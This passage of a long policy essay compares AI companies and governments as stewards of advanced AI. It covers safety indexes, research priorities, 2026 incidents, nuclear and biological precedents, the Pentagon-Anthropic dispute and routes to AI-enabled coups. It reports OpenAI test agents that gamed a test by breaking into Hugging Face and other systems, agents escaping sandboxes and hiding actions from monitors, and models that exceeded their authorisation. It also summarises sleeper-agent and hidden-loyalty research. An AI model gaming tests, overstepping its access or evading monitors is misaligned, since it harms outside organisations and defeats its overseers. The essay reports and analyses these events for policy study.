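The ranking partly supports the claim about research origins, because the three companies whose founders worried most about AI come first. But research origins alone don't guarantee a high rank, since Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory and their company came last. Special legal structures explain little of the ranking, since DeepMind, an ordinary division of a listed company, scored only slightly below OpenAI, which has a nonprofit.

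The index's grades should be read with caution. Companies that publish more have more to show the graders, who could not assess well-hidden work such as the protection of model weights. The institute also campaigns on these questions, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Small differences in grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition, but its score was within 0.02 of the higher grade.

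It is harder to dismiss the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything lasting in its place.

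According to the index, OpenAI's managers can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews whether a model is safe to release. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone below the top executives could halt a release that those executives wanted.

Limits on military work have lasted no better. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans. Anthropic did keep some limits at a financial cost, losing a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, which it feared could include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But when journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how its system had been used. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, since a person had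 made the final decision. A company can't easily enforce limits on its model if it doesn't know how customers have used it.

### Which dangers the companies study

Strauss and colleagues judged the companies' priorities by what they publish. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

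Judged by their published research, the companies look conscientious. About 16% of their papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

The companies' research focuses on models before their release, especially on training them to behave well and testing whether they do. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people are using a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found any of these subjects in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers.

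| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and faulty code | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall, so the companies did more than their share of the work on factual errors and faulty code, which customers notice and which lead them to stop paying. The companies did much less than their share on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. This is roughly what one would expect if commercial interests influenced the choice of subjects.

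Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy of prioritising unlikely catastrophes over harm that is already happening. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AGI might instead be glad that the companies study the model's own behaviour. The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and a keyword search will miss some papers. The count also leaves out the companies' unpublished research and the safety reports they publish with new models.

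One of the neglected subjects, reward hacking, was a main cause of the worst incident of 2026. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by cheating on a test.

### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The main one was a research model it never planned to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for ways to pass the test.

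The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

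OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't understand what the team had found, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public about an attack, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate.

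OpenAI then moved quickly. It connected the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its responsibility the next day. It isolated the model's weights and delayed other training. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", published a long technical account in August, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day.

The review that followed found much more unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, and by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The real systems that companies' agents reached without permission that year also included the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

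On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest case had occurred in April, about three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

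These are failures by the two companies with the highest safety grades, in tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. The incidents, which became public only after the index closed, suggest that its graders were right to be strict. They also expose a gap in the usual promises, most of which concern what a company will do before it releases a model. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for its tests, and the model that did most of the damage was never on sale to the public.

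### The pauses and what they cost

Both companies responded by holding back some of their work.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, by mid-August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
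| OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks, from 30 November |

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, produced much of the behaviour behind the July incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also has to monitor models more closely, which uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

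The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some escaped, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

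OpenAI's costs ran at about $84 billion a year in the third quarter, or roughly $2.5 billion for 11 days. Much of that paid for products that stayed on sale, so the idle training cost less than that. These pauses gave engineers time for worthwhile security repairs, but they were far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had written about.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing that month, so it lost an improvement but kept its main source of income.

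The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a company can decide alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the highest level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It imposed its strictest security rules, stopped many Astra projects that didn't yet meet them, and allowed others to continue. On 3 September it began releasing the model with its cyber abilities restricted.

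OpenAI did stop work and add safeguards, which can be read as a sign that the framework worked. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, and nobody outside the company had to agree. It was also revising the whole framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

Few people could have forced any of these decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI spends that much in about six minutes. Companies may also revise their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes.

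The federal government has shown it can act faster. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the department would have been much less likely to step in over the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew it existed.

### Letting evaluators in

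The promise to embed outside evaluators was meant to deal with this ignorance. Anthropic began to carry it out on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders would instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

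OpenAI had already run a smaller trial of something similar. The trial ended a month before Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI was comfortable with at the time than of what the company will eventually allow.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two |
| Duration | Continuing since October | 21 July to 11 August |
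| Access | Office, company hardware, and internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
| Publication | Findings without Anthropic's approval | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Redactions | Narrow, and METR may challenge them in public | OpenAI's right, and the evaluators could not reveal them independently |

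According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more flexible as it negotiated these terms. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

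During their short visit to OpenAI, the two evaluators found several weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's agents, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired the faults that affected its working safeguards. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators had not checked the repairs, and readers of the public summary can't check them either.

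Admitting evaluators takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks. The evaluators' main influence is publicity, which can embarrass a company that ignores them but can't stop it from training or releasing a model. The companies choose their own evaluators, and neither the promise nor the White House accord that both companies signed gives anyone a legal right of access.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff has raised doubts about how much it wants outsiders to learn. On 1 October, the day it resumed training, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Its security team had asked to see their personal phones and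 found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear.

OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out about safety. The researchers deny breaking the rules and say the company never explained in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026), OpenAI later mentioned a further breach of trust but did not describe it.

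Outsiders can't tell who is right. Model designs are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and any employer would investigate a leak. But the three researchers had been warning colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable and harder to monitor. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the investigation began after a September article claimed that Astra used such a design. In 2024 OpenAI also dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed.

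Anthropic's agreement with METR similarly bars METR's staff from seeing customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to follow, the evaluators might notice the effect in their tests, but they would have to rely on Anthropic to explain the cause.

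## How governments have handled dangerous technology

Companies hide the details of their models mainly to keep them from rivals. Governments can hide dangerous work from their own citizens for decades and imprison anyone who reveals it. But officials have no products to sell or share price to protect, so it is reasonable to hope they would take more care. Nuclear and biological weapons programmes are the best test of that hope, because governments have owned nearly all of them.

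### The American bomb programme

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. No outside regulator supervised it. Before the first test, in July 1945, its scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not, but nobody outside the project had a chance to check their work.

The Manhattan Project was less careful with people who didn't know it existed. In 1945 its doctors began injecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. By 1947 they and their colleagues had injected 18 people, almost none of whom had given informed consent.

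Insiders who objected to the Manhattan Project's direction had little influence. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Most Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a large programme in June 1942. American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they secretly estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. In 1961 analysts counted four. The United States, which had rushed to build its own, had about forty. Few people could have pointed out the error because the evidence was secret.

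The plutonium came from Hanford, a site on the Columbia River in Washington state. Its reactors and chemical plants released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it in 1945. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the privately owned Three Mile Island power station released about 15. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Nobody warned the families downwind, who drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. The Department of Energy published the records in 1986, after pressure from local campaigners and journalists. The site still has about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. The department expects the rest of the cleanup to cost more than $300 billion.

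It would be hard to blame what happened at Hanford on greed, because the chemical company DuPont built and ran the site for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946 on similar terms. The operators were in a hurry and worked for the government, which could keep the results secret. Aschenbrenner expects an American AGI project to use private contractors in much the same way.

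### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to the plant by plotting where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from it. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

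The plant's work broke the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had helped to bring into force four years earlier. Soviet leaders apparently assumed the United States was cheating too, though President Nixon had closed the American programme. Officials couldn't tell doctors what had made their patients ill without admitting to the violation.

Secrecy about a design fault in the reactor contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor's control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, had graphite tips. As the rods went in, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, so for a few seconds the reaction could speed up. Engineers had seen this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody corrected the fault or clearly explained the danger to the operators. On 26 April 1986, at the end of a badly run safety test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown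 button. The rods went in, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed.

Companies have had disasters too, so a list of state disasters can't show that states are worse. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American firm Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and a listed company owned the reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The Soviet disasters are also as much evidence about dictatorship as about public ownership. France's state-owned electricity company has run dozens of reactors since the 1970s without a disaster like Chernobyl.

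### The navy's reactors

The best evidence for public control is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover led for more than thirty years. By the programme's own count, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy used similar technology with much worse results. Eight men died within weeks of a reactor accident on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten died in 1985 when a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok. Both programmes belonged to states, so the difference must lie in how those states ran them.

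Rickover's office controlled each reactor from design to disposal, so no one could pass a problem to another department. He interviewed the officers who would run the reactors and stationed his own representatives at shipyards and contractors to report directly to him. He also went on the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine. His successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to live with the results of their decisions, and answer to both the navy and the Department of Energy.

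An AI project could copy much of the navy's reactor program, including the long terms of office and the inspectors. The slow pace would be harder to copy, because the navy improved a few related designs over decades, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. A reactor's crew also lives close to it and would be in danger if it failed, whereas most of the people a badly tested AI could hurt would have no part in running it.

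### Studies that compare owners directly

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. It uses air pollution records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and drinking water records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 utilities. Public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them.

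| Outcome | Public facilities, compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious ("high-priority") air violations | 20% more likely |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more likely |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely |

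If public plants and hospitals break air pollution rules 1.09 times as often as private ones but pay a fine only 0.8 times as often when they do, they are about 13% less likely to pay one overall. Konisky and Teodoro think the usual penalties work badly on governments. A city pays a fine out of its budget for services rather than out of profits, as a company would, and public managers can ask politicians to intervene on their behalf.

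These facilities weren't assigned to their owners at random. A town may end up running the old waterworks that no company wants, and the study's statistical controls can't remove every such difference. But the problem of punishing a public body would probably be worse for AI, because an inspector who might be able to fine a city waterworks would need courage to stop a project that the president considered essential to national defence. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but the Department of Energy, which owned the plant and had supervised the work, was never prosecuted.

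Most of the reactors studied in Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) were privately owned throughout, although the paper is sometimes taken as a comparison of public and private ownership. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's roughly 100 commercial reactors to companies that competed in the electricity market. Most of the sellers were also private firms, but regulators had set their prices to let them recover their costs. Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that altered safety at all reactors alike, such as new federal rules.

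She looked at unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it seems to have improved, even though the reactors were running more. Because the worst events are rare, the study is better evidence against a large decline in safety than for a large improvement. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that the same sales raised the reactors' output by about 10%, mainly because the new owners kept them running for more of the year.

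A competitive owner loses money every day its reactor is shut, and safety problems are a common reason for shutting one. An AI developer has less financial incentive to prevent safety problems, because it can keep selling a model that has a serious hidden fault. Every reactor also had federal inspectors on site before and after the sale who could order it to close. Hausman's result therefore suggests that the profit motive can be compatible with safety under a strong regulator, which AI companies don't have.

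### Five levels of security

Governments' strongest claim to be better than companies is in security. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It sorts defences into five levels by the attackers they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
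|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or hostile insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agency, ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading intelligence agency, top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

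It is difficult to say how secure the companies are because they keep their defences secret, for good reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard, close to level 3, meant to keep out most criminals and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim to stop the most sophisticated spies or insiders working for them. Companies have since spent much more on security. But in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents took over one of its research clusters, which makes it hard to believe the company could have kept out a thousand professionals with a billion dollars at the time.

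Selling a model makes it harder to protect. RAND suggests limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte. If a closed laboratory lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need nearly four months to copy them. But a company with a million customers reading answers at once might send out 40 megabytes a second, and a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need only about seven hours. The company could help by setting a separate limit on each machine, but a project with no customers would find it much easier to protect its weights.

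Some defences can come only from a state. Intelligence agencies can learn what foreign spies are planning and check job applicants against secret records. They can test a company's systems by attacking them with methods nearly as good as a hostile agency's, then tell the company what they found. Police can search homes and arrest suspects, and diplomats can threaten another government with consequences. To protect a private company in these ways, officials would have to share secrets with its staff.

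### What state programmes have lost

Governments have also lost some of their most valuable secrets. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was fenced and guarded, and the army censored its staff's letters. The Soviet Union still had several sources there, including Fuchs, Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he first passed on secrets, and David Greenglass, a machinist. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. The spies probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

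More recent thefts have been much larger, because a person can now carry a library on a small drive:

- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a huge number of secret files and gave many to journalists.
- In 2015 the government admitted that hackers, widely thought to be Chinese, had taken records on 21.5 million people from the office that handled its background checks. The records included applications for security clearances.
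- In 2016 a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, stole many of the agency's hacking tools. An internal review put the loss at up to 34 terabytes and found that the CIA might never have noticed if WikiLeaks had not published some of the material.
- In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released NSA hacking tools. Other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

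Snowden and Schulte had security clearances and were allowed in the building. Vetting and guards protect better against outsiders than against trusted staff. A frontier model may also be smaller than the data Schulte took. The WannaCry attack is perhaps the nearest precedent for a stolen model, because it hurt the public with a weapon that its makers had kept secret instead of telling software companies about the flaw it used.

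Even so, the agencies have resources no company can match, and they have kept many of their secrets. A government project would probably be more secure than the companies are now, but it would also be a more attractive target, since a rival would need to break into only one place.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government's treatment of AI companies gives some idea of what it would do with a project of its own. Its most serious conflict has been with Anthropic. The military was already using Claude in classified systems, and reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous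 weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the company to drop these exceptions, and it refused.

In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, though it could simply have bought from another company. It normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label let the Pentagon forbid its other contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the military. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision made under each in a separate court.

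In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, calling its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had broken the law it relied on and had punished the company for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the reasoning. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude once it was in use, the court thought it was enough that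 Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The government did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

On that reasoning, almost any AI developer could be a supply chain risk, since every developer trains its models and most can update them. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had read a law written for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, according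 to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation still stood.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on television the day after the company's stock-market debut. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that military suppliers make weapons, so a company that forbids them to use its software for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. The Pentagon has a reasonable point, because voters elect a president and Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how the armed forces fight. But the article also cites a CNBC report that American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was an urgent danger.

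The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of Bostrom's double veto. Anthropic's veto partly worked. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for the purposes Anthropic prohibits, and a court heard the company's complaint in public.

But Anthropic estimates that its exclusion over the refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even a fraction of that would discourage a smaller developer from refusing. The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from looking for other suppliers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that OpenAI was expanding its government work at the same time. The article describes the conflict as one over who decides which uses of AI are allowed, and predicts that the state will become less flexible as it depends more on the models.

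### Oversight without rules

The government has been much gentler about safety. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require any particular test, or a report when a model gained a particular ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed his June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary review.

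Later that month the government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. According to the Cairo Review, officials told the company they believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it, so its warning may have been both well informed and self-interested. The Cairo Review concludes that companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and that nobody had settled who has the authority to make it. Acting quickly helps in an emergency, but a company can't prepare for a standard that officials have not written down, and outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it fairly.

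The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was an attempt at something more regular. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
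2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The design is sensible, and the first layer directly addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord does say it may make sense to turn the steps into law one day.

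On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the name he now prefers for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The task force's purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

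The task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend what the federal government should do about them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the period began in early October, it will end around 31 January 2027. Clayton has also been running the White House cybersecurity office since November, and will do so until the Senate confirms a permanent head. The Justice Department has set up its own task force. Its main aims, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), are to coordinate prosecutions, protect American technology from foreign governments and criminals, and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation".

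On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the accord. The White House then announced the first deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should have announced how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January it should have minimum standards in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

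Deadlines make it easier for journalists and investors to notice a company that does nothing. But a company that misses them breaks no law, whereas Anthropic lost access to military contractors because it kept restrictions it considered a safety measure. Michael, who calls Anthropic a risk to his department, also sits on the task force that deals with Anthropic about the accord. An independent regulator would separate those two jobs.

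## Control by one person or an autocratic government

Regulators, courts and armies restrain a ruler because the people who work in them can refuse his orders. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. The soldiers didn't do it, and within three hours of the declaration 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. Yoon lawfully commanded the army, but he needed several hundred people to carry out an order they thought was wrong.

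AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would let a ruler govern without their cooperation. In a human army, some units obey an order while others hesitate, and each watches what the rest do. Ten thousand drones running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse, depending largely on who trained the model and wrote its instructions.

Rulers also depend on their people's work. A government funded by taxes has to keep its taxpayers productive and reasonably content, while one funded by oil can often neglect its people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI could put many more governments in the position of an oil state.

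### Three routes to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

The most open way for a president or general to seize power is to replace his staff with AI systems loyal to him. He might have respectable reasons at first, such as cost or speed, but each replacement removes somebody who could have refused an order. He wouldn't have to replace everyone, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

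A government project is the most exposed to control by one person, because the president who directed the developer would also command the armed forces. An autocrat already has both powers. Under soft nationalisation, a president would at least have to persuade or compel a company. Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI and, for critical work, to buy it from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon has instead tried to exclude one of its few possible suppliers because that company set limits on its model.

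A few insiders at an AI developer could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. This would be hard to notice because the model would pass its tests and, once the military or government was using it, act for the insiders only when it had an opportunity. If AI did most of the work of building its successors, the model could also pass the loyalty on to them.

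Nobody has publicly reported a model in service that was built with a secret aim, but experiments suggest that a developer could make one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An army that bought a model from a company would often have the same limited access as the fourth team.

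Some cruder cases have come to light without anyone looking for them. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July users found that a new version sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. They noticed quickly because the bias appeared in ordinary answers, so they would not notice a loyalty that stayed hidden until a crisis.

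When a few people control an AI's training and no outsider can inspect it, someone could give the AI hidden loyalties, whether the developer is a company with one owner or a secret government project. An international project might be the least exposed to this risk if engineers from several countries could all examine the training, because they would have good reason to look for one another's tampering.

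The last route is exclusive access, in which the people who control the best AI keep it for themselves. They could run a huge number of copies to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade the public, and might build up their power for some time before attempting a coup. A larger lead over everyone else would improve their chances, so this risk is the main weakness of any plan that allows one project and bans the rest. A company that got far ahead of its rivals would pose the same risk.

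Safety precautions can increase this danger. OpenAI restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, and never planned to release the model that attacked Hugging Face. There are good reasons to keep such abilities from the public, but doing so leaves the developer's staff with tools that few others have. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers share their strongest systems with several other institutions. These could include a legislature or an auditor, though each additional copy is another that could be stolen.

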